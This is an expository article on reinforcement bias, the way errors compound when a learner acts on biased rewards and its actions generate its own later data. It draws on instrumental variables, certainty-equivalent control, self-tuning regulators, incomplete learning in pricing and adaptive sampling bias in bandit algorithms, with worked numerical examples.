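# Reinforcement bias: how errors compound when a learner's decisions generate its own training data

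## Policies, rewards, confounding and instruments

Reinforcement bias is an error that builds up when a learner uses biased reward data to choose its actions, and those actions then generate the data for its next round of learning. The learner can be a person, a firm or an algorithm. The subject lies between reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions well by trial and error, and econometrics, the statistics economists use to separate causes from correlations. The name comes from *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021), whose main example is a delivery platform deciding how strongly to reward its riders for good performance.

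Platforms such as Meituan and Uber Eats want to maximise their long-run value, but many of a pay scheme's effects on that value appear long after a manager has to choose the scheme. In the meantime, the manager has performance scores based on delivery times, short-term profit, total order value and customer ratings. If she ties riders' bonuses to these scores, riders have a reason to raise them in ways that don't improve the service, such as pressing customers for good ratings. A customer may give a good rating but remain unhappy and order less often afterwards. Stronger bonuses widen the gap between the scores and the value they are supposed to measure.

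Later the manager regresses the recorded scores on bonus levels. Bonuses look more effective than they are, so she raises them. The next records come from riders with even more reason to inflate their scores, and she may again conclude that the bonus is too low. In Li and colleagues' simplified model of this story, her estimate eventually settles above the bonus's true effectiveness. The model illustrates the mechanism and uses no data from either company.

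### Rewards and policies

The true value of an action is its latent reward, r. The learner wants to maximise it but sees only the observed reward, R, which differs from it by an error ε:

R = r + ε

For the platform, r is the contribution to long-run value and R is the score. The error is unbiased if it averages to zero in every situation S and for every action A (E[ε | S, A] = 0). Standard reinforcement learning methods assume this. A customer who taps the wrong star by accident adds unbiased noise. But when riders press customers for ratings to earn a bonus, the average error rises above zero, and it rises further as the bonus grows. Li and colleagues mention other sources of bias: a firm may leave indirect costs such as riders' safety out of its measure, or whoever evaluates the scoring system may gain from its success and exaggerate the results.

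A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each situation, for instance "set the bonus in proportion to the number of active users". A random policy gives each action a probability. The behaviour policy is the one that generated the data under analysis, and it may not be the one the analyst wants to know about. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes off-policy learning, which uses data that some other behaviour policy produced, from online learning, in which the learner applies its own policies and observes the outcomes. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, based on whether the behaviour policy stays fixed or adapts to newly collected data, as the bonus manager's does at every review.

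### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest models of repeated choice are called bandits, after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives information before choosing. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a doctor as its running example. She reads a patient's history (the context), prescribes a treatment (the arm) and observes the result, but not what would have happened under the other treatments.

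In the usual formal version, as in *Taming the Monster* (2014), a context and a list of rewards, one for each action, are drawn together in each round. The draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across rounds. The learner's log is not i.i.d., because it records only the reward for the chosen action, and that choice depended on earlier rewards.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses, over all rounds, compared with always taking the best action. If regret per round shrinks to zero, the learner is in effect finding the best action. A learner that settles on an inferior action keeps losing the same amount every round. Keeping regret low requires some exploration, which means choosing seemingly inferior actions in order to learn about them. When rewards are biased, a platform can approach the best achievable score while its losses in latent reward, the true value, keep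 growing. Regret therefore has to be measured in latent reward.

In a contextual bandit, the learner's choice doesn't affect later contexts. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner's action can affect the next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Li and colleagues take the platform's monthly active users as the state and the strength of the bonus scheme as the action. The bonus affects service, which affects the number of users next month.

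Since consequences now stretch into the future, the learner needs a way to add them up. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies each reward once for every period of delay. At γ = 0.95, for example, a reward ten periods away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

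Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available in it. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. An actual learner has to use R in place of r. If every score were one point too high, every Q-value would rise by 20 and the ranking of actions would not change. But an overstatement that grows with the bonus can change the ranking, and therefore the policy.

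### Error in the reward, choice of the data, or both

A learner can go wrong because its rewards contain a biased error or because it chooses its own samples. These are separate problems with different remedies, and they can occur together.

| Problem | Error in the observed reward | What determines the next data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive sampling bias | Averages to zero | The learner's past outcomes |
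| Ordinary endogeneity bias | Correlated with contexts or actions | A fixed behaviour policy |
| Self-fulfilling bias, reinforcement bias | Correlated with contexts or actions | The learner's own estimates |

Foster and Rakhlin give a small example in which the choice of samples does damage even though every reward is accurate. One arm always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The learner tries each arm once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, the better arm pays nothing on its first trial. Its average is then zero, so the learner never tries it again and never corrects the estimate. The learner then loses 1/4 per round on average, or about 250 over a thousand rounds. Bad luck on later trials can have the same effect, which raises the total chance of getting stuck to one in three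 if ties go to the better arm.

Foster and Rakhlin trace the failure to partial feedback. If the learner saw the rewards from both arms in every round, the same greedy rule would work. The remedy is to explore. In the simplest version, ε-greedy, the learner picks an arm at random with a small probability ε in each round (this ε is unrelated to the error above). If ε is tuned suitably, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, so the regret per round goes to zero.

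Endogeneity, a separate problem, is correlation between an explanatory variable (a context or an action) and the error term. It often arises from a confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the explanatory variable and the observed reward. For example, an analyst might run a regression on confounded records of bonuses and scores from years when the platform followed one fixed rule. Her coefficient would be wrong, and ten times as many records would only make the same wrong coefficient look more precise. Her conclusions would not change the records, however. Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022), in *Causal Bandits*, point out that the leading algorithms for linear bandits, in which reward is a linear function of the arms' recorded features, have regret guarantees that assume those features are uncorrelated with the error. Economic settings often violate this assumption.

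The bonus manager has both problems, since her scores are biased and her estimates determine which bonuses, and so which scores, she will see next. Reinforcement bias is the broad term for what happens when a learner with biased observed rewards keeps adjusting its policy to its own estimates. In contextual bandits, the resulting long-run error is called self-fulfilling bias. Li and colleagues distinguish reinforcement bias from adaptive sampling bias, which analysts can treat, for example, by inverse propensity weighting. This method divides each observation by the probability with which the policy chose that action, so that rarely chosen actions count for more, but it does not correct scores that riders have inflated.

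An estimate is a fixed point if the learner acts on it, re-estimates from the resulting data, and gets the same estimate again. A stable fixed point can still be wrong.

### How an instrument removes confounding

The standard tool against endogeneity is an instrument, a variable that shifts the endogenous variable but is unrelated to the error in the observed reward. A small example with a fixed dataset shows how it works. Let A be the size of a bonus, and let

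A = Z + U and R = A + U,

where Z and U are independent of each other and each has variance 1. One extra unit of bonus adds exactly one unit of latent reward, so the true effect is 1. U is a confounder. It could be a holiday week, when the platform pays more because demand is high and customers in a good mood rate generously whatever the service was like. The analyst has no record of it. Z is a lottery that moved some bonuses up and others down.

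Ordinary regression divides the covariance of A and R by the variance of A. Since R = Z + 2U, the covariance is 1 + 2 = 3, and the variance of A is 2. The coefficient is therefore 3/2 = 1.5, which is 50% larger than the true effect. Half of the variation in bonuses comes from the lottery, where one unit of bonus goes with one unit of score, and the other half comes from holidays, where one unit of bonus goes with two. The regression coefficient is the average of these two rates.

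The instrument isolates the lottery's half:

Cov(Z, R) / Cov(Z, A) = 1 / 1 = 1

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) gets the same number with two regressions. The first regresses A on Z and keeps the predicted bonus, which here is Z. The second regresses R on that prediction. The rest of R is 2U, which is uncorrelated with Z, so the slope is 1. 2SLS is less precise than ordinary regression. If Z and U are normally distributed and there are 100 observations, ordinary regression gives an incorrect estimate of about 1.5 with a standard error of 0.05, while 2SLS gives about 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

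Z in this example could be the learner's own exploration. Li and colleagues distinguish exploration from instruments: exploration supplies experience of other actions, which is biased if the scores are biased, whereas an instrument supplies variation in the action that is unrelated to the error. Here, ordinary regression returns 1.5 even though the lottery is already in the data. The lottery helps only when the analyst has recorded Z separately and uses it to estimate the effect.

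### Relevance and exclusion

An instrument has to meet two conditions. Relevance requires that it really does shift the endogenous variable, and this the data can show. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a set of guidelines for applied economists, gives the traditional rule of thumb, an F statistic of at least 10 for the instrument in the first-stage regression. Exclusion requires that the instrument affects the observed reward only through the endogenous variable and is unrelated to the error. (Some authors split this in two and call the second half independence.)

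The bonus example shows why data alone cannot establish whether the exclusion restriction holds. Suppose the true effect of the bonus were 0.5, the lottery had a direct effect of 0.5 on scores, perhaps because winners told their customers about it, and the confounder had a weight of 1.5. Then R = 0.5A + 0.5Z + 1.5U, which again equals Z + 2U, so every observation is the same as before. An analyst who sees only Z, A and R cannot distinguish the two cases with any amount of data, yet the instrument's estimate of 1 is correct in the original case and twice the true effect in this one. Delbianco (2026), in *Testing the Exclusion Restriction with a Single Instrument*, explains the general problem: the covariances give only two numbers, the instrument's effect on the action and its total effect on the outcome, but there are three unknowns.

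Two obvious checks of an instrument's validity fail. The first is to add Z to the ordinary regression and test whether its coefficient is zero. In the original example, exclusion holds, but R equals 2A − Z exactly, so the coefficient on Z is −1. In Delbianco's simulations with confounding, this check wrongly rejected a valid instrument in at least 99.8% of samples. The second is to look for correlation between the instrument and the 2SLS residuals. Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025) explain in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* that with as many instruments as endogenous variables, 2SLS sets this correlation to zero by construction, whether or not the instrument is valid.

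Violations of exclusion also bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak. By Delbianco's algebra, the error in the estimate equals the instrument's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the action. If the true effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0.1, the estimate is 1.1 when the lottery moves bonuses one for one, and 2 when it moves them a tenth as much.

Tests of instrument validity exist, but each requires an added assumption. With more instruments than endogenous variables, analysts can use the Sargan–Hansen test, which in effect checks whether the instruments give consistent estimates, though it can miss some invalid instruments. Scheidegger and colleagues assume that the error averages to zero at every value of the instrument, which is stronger than zero correlation, and then use machine learning to look for any pattern in the residuals that the instrument predicts.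 Delbianco assumes a hidden common cause whose distribution is not bell-shaped. On a well-known dataset of 3,010 people, in which growing up near a college is the instrument for schooling, Delbianco's test was inconclusive.

Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved Judea Pearl's 1995 conjecture that if the endogenous variable is continuous and the relationships between the variables can take any form, a model with a valid instrument can reproduce every possible pattern of data. Even an infinite sample could not then show that an instrument is invalid. Gunsilius also showed that fairly weak restrictions, such as requiring the relationships to be continuous, make a test possible in theory. In practice, according to *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), researchers have to argue for exclusion from theory, expertise in the field or a natural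 experiment.

If the platform assigns the bonus by lottery, it has the strongest available argument that holiday weeks don't bias the estimate. The lottery does much less to rule out bias from score inflation that the bonus itself causes. Suppose there is no confounder, and each unit of bonus adds one unit of real value and half a unit of inflated ratings. Then R = 1.5A, and the instrument gives 1.5, the same as ordinary regression, because randomly changing the bonus also changes the inflation. An instrument for this platform would have to change the bonus without changing the inflation, and the manager would need to know a good deal about her riders to argue that she had found one.

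## Controllers and firms that learn from their own choices (1970s and 1980s)

The bonus manager works with inflated scores. In the 1970s, control engineers and economists studied learners whose measurements were mostly unbiased. They found that acting on estimates can by itself cut off the information needed to correct those estimates, though in some cases this does no harm.

### How feedback hides a system's parameters

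Suppose an engineer wants to hold the thickness of paper coming off a machine at its target. Let y be the deviation from the target and u the correction she applies:

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

Here a is the share of a deviation that persists into the next period, b is the effect of one unit of correction, and e is independent noise. She knows neither a nor b. Her controller works by feedback: it sets u(t) = −k y(t), where k is called the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

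y(t+1) = (a − bk) y(t) + e(t+1)

As long as k stays fixed, the records depend on a and b only through a − bk.

Let the true values be a = 0.9 and b = 1, and let k = 0.5. After a deviation of 10, the controller applies −5, and the expected next deviation is 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. An engineer who believed that a = 1.4 and b = 2 would expect 1.4 × 10 − 2 × 5, which is also 4. The two pairs give the same prediction for every deviation, so no amount of data from this controller can separate them. Even a = 0.4 and b = 0 fits, which would mean that the correction has no effect. The difference matters because the engineer needs k = a/b to cancel the expected deviation completely, and a/b is 0.9 for the true pair but 0.7 for the pair she believed.

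Closed-loop identification is the engineering term for estimating a system while its feedback is running. One way to tell the two pairs apart is to change the gain. At k = 0.7, a − bk is 0.2 for the true pair and 0 for the rival. Combining this measurement of 0.2 with the 0.4 measured at the original gain gives b = 1 and a = 0.9. Another way is to add variation to u that does not depend on y.

If the gain had been 0.9 from the start, the records would have fitted every pair with a − 0.9b = 0. For all of these pairs except a = b = 0, the best gain is a/b = 0.9, so the engineer would have the right controller without knowing a or b.

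### Acting as if the estimate were true

Certainty-equivalent control is a simple way to combine learning and control. After each period, the controller estimates the parameters and then takes the action that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. A fully optimal controller would also account for how each action improves later estimates, but Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, wrote that this solution requires "exorbitant calculations".

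Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated certainty-equivalent control in a model with two unknowns, an intercept and a slope. Suppose output is y = 1 + 2x plus noise and the target is 5, so the correct input is x = 2. Each period the learner fits a line by least squares and chooses the x at which that line reaches 5. In the simulations the input converged to its correct value. Taylor and Anderson reported that the evidence did not confirm the same for the individual estimates of the intercept and slope, and that if these converge at all, they do so at a rate of about 1/log t. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. For example, Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe the study as demonstrating that the estimates themselves converge to the truth.

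That is extremely slow, because to halve a quantity that shrinks like 1/log t, the learner has to square the number of observations, for example from 100 to 10,000. A regression needs spread in x to estimate a slope, and successful control reduces that spread. If x approaches its final value with an error of about 1/√t, the squared errors shrink like 1/t and add up to only about log t. The variance of the slope estimate is inversely proportional to that sum. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, suggested modified rules that gave better estimates with a relatively small loss in control performance.

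Sternby (1978), in *Certainty Equivalence and An Identification Problem from Econometry*, explained the simulations with differential equations that approximate the path of the estimates. The estimates can settle anywhere on a line of parameter pairs. In the example, an intercept of 3 and a slope of 1 also make x = 2 the recommended input and predict an output of 5 there, so the learner never gets data that contradict them. Sternby concluded that the input will reach its correct value, but the estimates in general will not. Irregular changes in the target or in the other inputs would fix this, because a wrong parameter pair that predicts the right output at one input predicts the wrong output at others.

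### How certainty-equivalent control can fail

Sternby's learner could choose any input, but real controls have limits. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) presents Taylor and Anderson's rule in a form that keeps the input between a minimum and a maximum. According to den Boer and Zwart, Lai and Robbins proved in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (1982) that, for some parameter values, the input under this bounded rule has a positive probability of converging to a wrong value.

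In the same example, let x lie between 0 and 4, and let the learner start with one trial at x = 1 and one at x = 2. The expected outputs are 3 and 5, but large random errors produce readings of 12 and 11. The fitted line is then y = 13 − x, which slopes the wrong way. To bring the output down to 5, the learner would raise x to 8, but it has to stop at the limit of 4. The true output there averages 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, and the wrong line also predicts 13 − 4 = 9. Later readings at 4 therefore match the prediction on average but give no information about the slope, which still depends on the first two trials. Unless the noise in the next few readings happens to tilt the line back, the learner stays at 4 forever, with an average output of 9 instead of the target of 5.

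Without the limit, it would have tried x = 8 and gotten about 17 instead of the predicted 5, which would have revealed the error. In Sternby's analysis too, a slope estimate with the wrong sign is unstable. The limit allows the estimate to settle at a value with the wrong sign.

The practical importance of this result is less clear. Den Boer and Zwart, who extended the proof to a firm setting prices, point out that the probability of getting stuck at the limit may be very small, and that a manager who saw prices sitting at the ceiling would raise the ceiling. But Keskin and Zeevi showed that a learner can get stuck without such limits. In their example the output is θx plus noise, θ is 2.5, and the learner sets x equal to its estimate of θ minus 1. If the estimate comes near 1, x comes near zero, and at x = 0 the output is pure noise. Smaller inputs give weaker information, so the estimate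 moves less and the input stays small. About 20% of 2,000 simulated runs were near the wrong value of 1 after 10,000 periods, and the same runs were still there after 30,000. One of their applications is a doctor who knows the average response to a standard dose. She can learn how sensitive patients are only by departing from that dose, but her own estimates can lead her back to it.

### Why a firm may rationally stop experimenting

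Certainty-equivalent learners don't plan their experiments, but even a learner that does can settle on the wrong choice. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) had already shown this for a firm that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely a customer is to buy at either. The firm follows the best possible plan, which accounts for what it will learn from each sale or refusal. Still, with positive probability, it tries the better price only a finite number of times and then charges the worse one forever.

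The explanation is the cost of further experiments. Take a simplified case, in which a shop knows that its usual price brings in 50 cents per customer on average. A price of $1 would sell to either 60% or 30% of customers, bringing in 60 or 30 cents, and the shop gives probability q to the higher figure. Suppose, generously, that a single trial would settle the question. The trial costs 50 − 60q − 30(1 − q) = 20 − 30q cents in expected revenue. With probability q it leads to a gain of 10 cents on every later customer, which at a discount factor of 0.95 is worth 190 cents today. The trial is worthwhile only if

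190q > 20 − 30q, or q > 1/11

A real trial produces only one sale or one refusal, which is weaker evidence, so the actual threshold is higher. If q starts at 1/2, five refusals in a row reduce it to about 6%, and by then the shop has given up. Even if 60% of customers would buy, there is a 1% chance that the first five all refuse. The shop then returns to its usual price, where sales give no information about the $1 price, so its belief never changes again. A more patient shop experiments for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold under the same generous assumption is about 2%, and it remains above zero for any factor below 1.

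Rothschild called this outcome incomplete learning. The greedy learner described earlier can rule out the better arm after one unlucky payout. Rothschild's firm instead stops experimenting when its own evidence indicates that another experiment would cost more than it is worth in discounted profit, even if the firm is still uncertain which arm is better.

In Rothschild's model, sales at one price give the firm no information about demand at the other. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied a firm that can charge any price and knows that demand follows one of two straight lines, but not which. Sales at almost any price therefore give it information about the whole curve. If the lines cross, however, both predict the same sales at one price, so sales there don't help the firm tell the lines apart. McLennan showed that an optimal policy can converge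 to that price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) note in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that the proof depends on discounting and that McLennan aimed only to show that such cases exist.

Harrison and colleagues worked out a numerical example for a short-sighted seller, who maximises expected revenue from the next customer. The probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p (the steep line) or 0.8 − 0.3p (the flat line). The best price is 0.78 for the steep line and 1.33 for the flat one. Suppose the seller puts probability 2/3 on the flat line. Her average demand curve is then 1 − 0.5p, and her best price is 1. Both lines give a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes her beliefs, and she keeps charging 1. She loses 6% of the attainable revenue if the flat line is true and 8% if the steep one is.

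The seller can also drift toward that belief from a different starting point. Harrison and colleagues proved that with linear demand her belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. By their formula, a seller who starts at 50–50 is certain to get stuck if the flat line is true and has a 50% chance of getting stuck if the steep one is. A little experimentation prevents this. When they barred prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the expected loss over 10,000 customers was only about seven customers' worth of ideal profit.

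The trap also depends on the shape of demand. In another of their examples, with S-shaped demand curves, the seller's preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as her belief changes, so she never charges the uninformative price of 0.95 and learns the truth quickly. In a more general setting, *Optimal learning by experimentation* (1991) found that local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness, are crucial to whether a learner eventually reaches the highest payoff.

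### Steering to a target and searching for a maximum

Sternby's learner chooses the right input despite having the wrong parameters, while the short-sighted seller's beliefs and price are both wrong. Den Boer and Zwart explain the difference. In both problems, infinitely many false estimates lead to data that confirm them, in the sense that the average output at the chosen input matches the learner's prediction. A learner with a target output of 5 always picks the input at which it predicts 5, so if the data confirm the prediction, the average output is 5 and the learner has reached its target.

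A seller trying to maximize revenue has no such guarantee. Suppose true demand at price p is 10 − p, so the best price is 5 and revenue is 25. A seller who believes demand is 4 − 0.25p will charge 8 and expect to sell 2 units. On average she does sell 2, for revenue of 16. Her data confirm her estimate of demand at a price of 8, but she chose that price using her estimate of the slope too, and she can't check the slope while she keeps charging 8.

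The difference also affects how fast a good learner can improve. According to den Boer and Zwart, Lai and Robbins found a modified rule for the steering problem whose regret grows only as log T. For pricing, the best achievable rate in several settings is √T. Den Boer and Zwart come close to it by keeping each new price out of an interval around the average of past prices, and letting the interval shrink slowly. (Later researchers also used random price shocks as instruments.)

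### The self-tuning regulator

So far the noise has been independent from one period to the next. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, allowed it to be correlated, which makes least squares biased. Their regulator re-estimates a simple model by least squares in every period and applies the control that would be best if the model were true. They proved that if the estimates converge, the regulator ends up with the minimum-variance control law, the one an engineer would compute if she knew the parameters. They called this "somewhat surprising since the least squares estimate is biased".

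Åström's simplest example, with the sign of a changed to match the paper machine above, is

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1) + c e(t)

Each disturbance e(t) now also affects the following period, with coefficient c. The explanatory variable y(t) contains e(t) too, so it is endogenous. No controller can anticipate e(t+1), so the best possible result is y(t+1) = e(t+1), which requires a gain of k = (a + c)/b. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.5, that gain is 1.4.

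The regulator takes no account of c. It assumes that b = 1, estimates a, and uses the estimate â as its gain, so that u(t) = −â y(t). To estimate a, it regresses y(t+1) − u(t) on y(t). If the gain has been constant at â, the slope of that regression is

â + Cov(y(t+1), y(t)) / Var(y(t))

The new estimate equals the old one only if successive deviations are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated at â = 1.4, because y(t) then equals e(t). So 1.4 is a fixed point, and Åström showed that it is the only fixed point at which the system is stable.

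The estimate of 1.4 is 0.5 above the true value of a, but a regulator that used the true value, 0.9, would do worse. Its deviations would be e(t+1) + 0.5e(t), with a variance 25% above the minimum. Today's deviation predicts tomorrow's partly because deviations persist (0.9) and partly because the noise has an after-effect (0.5). Good control has to cancel both, and the biased coefficient is their sum. The regulator can also use the wrong value of b and still reach the best gain. If b were really 2, the fixed point would be 0.7, which is the best gain in that case.

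The loop is harmless because the estimate stops changing under the same condition that makes the control optimal. As long as today's deviation helps to predict tomorrow's, the regulator could do better, and its estimate keeps changing. This works only if the error is part of what the engineer wants to control. The after-effect of a disturbance makes the paper thicker or thinner, and she wants to remove it whatever its cause. Inflation in customer ratings is not part of what the platform wants, so even a regulator that controlled the scores perfectly could lead the platform to set the wrong bonus.

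The 1973 theorem assumed convergence, but Åström mentioned examples by his colleague Lennart Ljung in which the estimates do not converge. Proofs for particular algorithms followed. Rootzén and Sternby (1984), in *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation*, showed that one class of self-tuning regulators converges to the desired control laws when the noise is independent and normally distributed. Kumar and Praly (1986), in *Self-Tuning and Convergence of Parameter Estimates in Minimum Variance Tracking*, credited Becker, Kumar and Wei with a proof for minimum-variance control when the noise is correlated. Kumar and Praly (1987) proved that adaptive controllers can achieve the smallest possible average squared error in following a changing target. Their proof that the parameter estimates also converge to the true values required the target to vary richly enough.

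Industry was using self-tuning controllers before the proofs were available. By 1975, Åström could list a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker among the applications, and the supertanker had been sailing with a self-tuning autopilot for more than a year.

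## How harmless noise becomes bias when the learner picks the samples (from 1993)

Rothschild's shop may abandon the better price after a run of unlucky refusals, which leaves it with too low an estimate of how well that price sells. Averaging the estimates of many such shops would not cancel the error, because shops with lucky early sales keep testing the price and their estimates drift back towards the truth, while unlucky shops stop testing it and their estimates stay too low. This adaptive sampling bias arises even if every observation is unbiased.

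### Two draws and a hot stove

Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was +1.

| Draws | Probability | Sample mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | 1/2 | −1 |

The expected sample mean is 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25, even though the draws are fair. Four typical learners make six draws between them, three of +1 and three of −1. The mean is negative because a second draw dilutes a good first draw, while a bad first draw counts in full.

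Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They explored the possibility that learning itself produces the aversion to risk and change that people often attribute to character or culture.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that bias arises even if the learner only samples an option less after poor results, without avoiding it completely. In one example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws twice, then ten more times if the first two draws average above zero, but only once more if they average below. A first average of 1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, because the first two draws are only 2 of the 12 observations. A first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected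 −2/3, because they are 2 of 3. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% end up with an average below zero. The bias is larger when payoffs are more variable.

A Bayesian learner, who updates less after a small sample, avoids only part of the problem. Denrell proved that if such learners start from a correct prior, their average belief stays equal to the average true value. With normal distributions, though, most of them still end up believing the value is below that average. Learners with bad early results collect little further data, so few of them climb back above the average. More fall below it after good early results, because those learners collect a lot more data. The learners who remain above the average are far enough above it to balance the rest.

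Denrell says the hot stove effect has good experimental support in individuals. Researchers have also used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why bad online reviews persist, since these reviews put off buyers who might have written better ones.

The same mechanism can make an algorithm act as if it disliked risk. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied an ε-greedy learner that chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and the gamble above. The exploration rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops trying both. Even so, the probability that it picks the safe option approaches one. While its total winnings from the gamble are positive, it gambles in almost every round, and the total soon returns to zero. Once the total is negative, the learner gambles only when it explores, so the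 total can take a very long time to recover. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lender using such an algorithm could turn away groups with more variable credit histories, even if those groups are just as likely to repay.

### What decides the sign

Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that under two conditions, no arm of a bandit has an expected sample mean above its true mean. The first condition, "Exploit", requires that a higher sample mean never makes the learner less likely to pick an arm, other things being equal. The second, "Independence of Irrelevant Options", requires that when the learner passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. Greedy and ε-greedy learners meet both conditions, as do several more sophisticated algorithms. The bias is strictly negative unless the number of draws from an arm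 is unrelated to its own results.

The best arm can have the largest bias. In Nie and colleagues' smallest example, the learner tries each of two arms once and gives a third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to the first arm. If the first arm succeeds 90% of the time and the second 80%, their formulas give expected estimates of 0.864 and 0.792. The first arm's result affects which arm gets the third trial whenever the second arm succeeds, while the second arm's result affects it only when the first arm fails, which is rare.

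Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derived a formula that explains the sign. Let N be the number of draws from an arm, M their sample mean and μ the true mean. The learner decides on each draw before seeing its payoff, so the expected sum of the payoffs is μE[N]. That sum is also M × N, which means that E[MN] = μE[N]. Subtracting E[M]E[N] from both sides and rearranging gives

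E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N]

In the two-draw example, the covariance is 0.375 and the average number of draws is 1.5, so the bias is −0.25. It is negative because good results lead to more draws.

If good results lead to fewer draws, the bias is positive. Someone who flips a fair coin until the first heads, and then reports the share of heads, will report 69% on average. Shin and colleagues separate three ways in which data can influence an estimate:

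- Drawing more from an arm after good results makes its sample mean too low.
- Ending the experiment sooner after good results makes it too high.
- Reporting on whichever arm looks best also makes it too high.

Each of these signs holds if the other two decisions don't depend on the data. When all three depend on the data, the bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues proved that it is positive for lil'UCB. This algorithm searches for the best arm, stops once one arm has received a large enough share of the draws, and reports that arm. Nie and colleagues' result applies to an arm and an end date fixed in advance, and Shin and colleagues criticised it as misleading for practitioners. A firm that deploys the winning arm may get less than it expected from its records.

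### How large the bias is

A standard bandit algorithm, UCB1, adds a bonus to each arm's sample mean and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus in round t is √(2 log t / n) for an arm with n draws so far, so rarely tried arms get a larger one. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias for UCB1 and related algorithms over a large number of rounds T. If m arms tie for best, the expected error of each one's sample mean, measured in standard errors, is approximately

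−σ(1 − 1/m) / √(2 log T)

where σ is the standard deviation of the arm's rewards. For an inferior arm, the factor (1 − 1/m) becomes 1. A unique best arm has a much smaller bias, because the learner ends up drawing it in almost every round, whatever its latest results.

With σ close to 1, three tied arms and 1,000 rounds, the bias is about 0.18 standard errors. It shrinks so slowly that halving it would take a trillion rounds. An inferior arm gets only about log T draws, so its small sample is a bigger problem for an analyst than its bias. But a tied arm gets a fixed share of all the draws, so an analyst would normally trust its mean.

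Wang and colleagues also calculated the effect on statistical tests for normally distributed rewards. Suppose an analyst tests whether a tied arm's true mean is lower than some claimed value, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the actual risk is about 6.8%, and with 10,000 rounds it is still about 6.6%. Tests in the other direction give too few false alarms. An ordinary two-sided 95% confidence interval still contains the true mean close to 95% of the time, because it lies too low more often and too high less often, and the two changes nearly cancel. The bias therefore matters most for one-sided decisions, such as stopping a medical treatment because it doesn't seem to work.

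A larger bonus reduces the bias by making the algorithm's choices less sensitive to luck, but it also makes the algorithm draw more often from inferior arms. Among the UCB algorithms that Wang and colleagues studied, halving the bias quadruples the regret.

### Weighting by known probabilities

If the learner chooses at random with known probabilities, an analyst can remove the bias by inverse propensity weighting. For example, the two-draw rule could have the learner try again after a loss with probability 0.2. The analyst would then divide each payoff by the probability that the learner would make that draw, add up the results, and divide the total by two, the number of rounds, even if the learner drew only once.

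| Draws | Probability | Sample mean | Weighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, no second draw | 0.40 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1, +1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0.05 | −1 | −3 |
| **Expected value** | | **−0.2** | **0** |

A second draw after a loss counts five times, to make up for the four in five that the learner skipped. In general, a draw that happens with probability e and is weighted by 1/e contributes e × μ/e = μ on average, whatever came before it. Weighting can't correct the original rule, because under that rule the learner never drew again after a loss.

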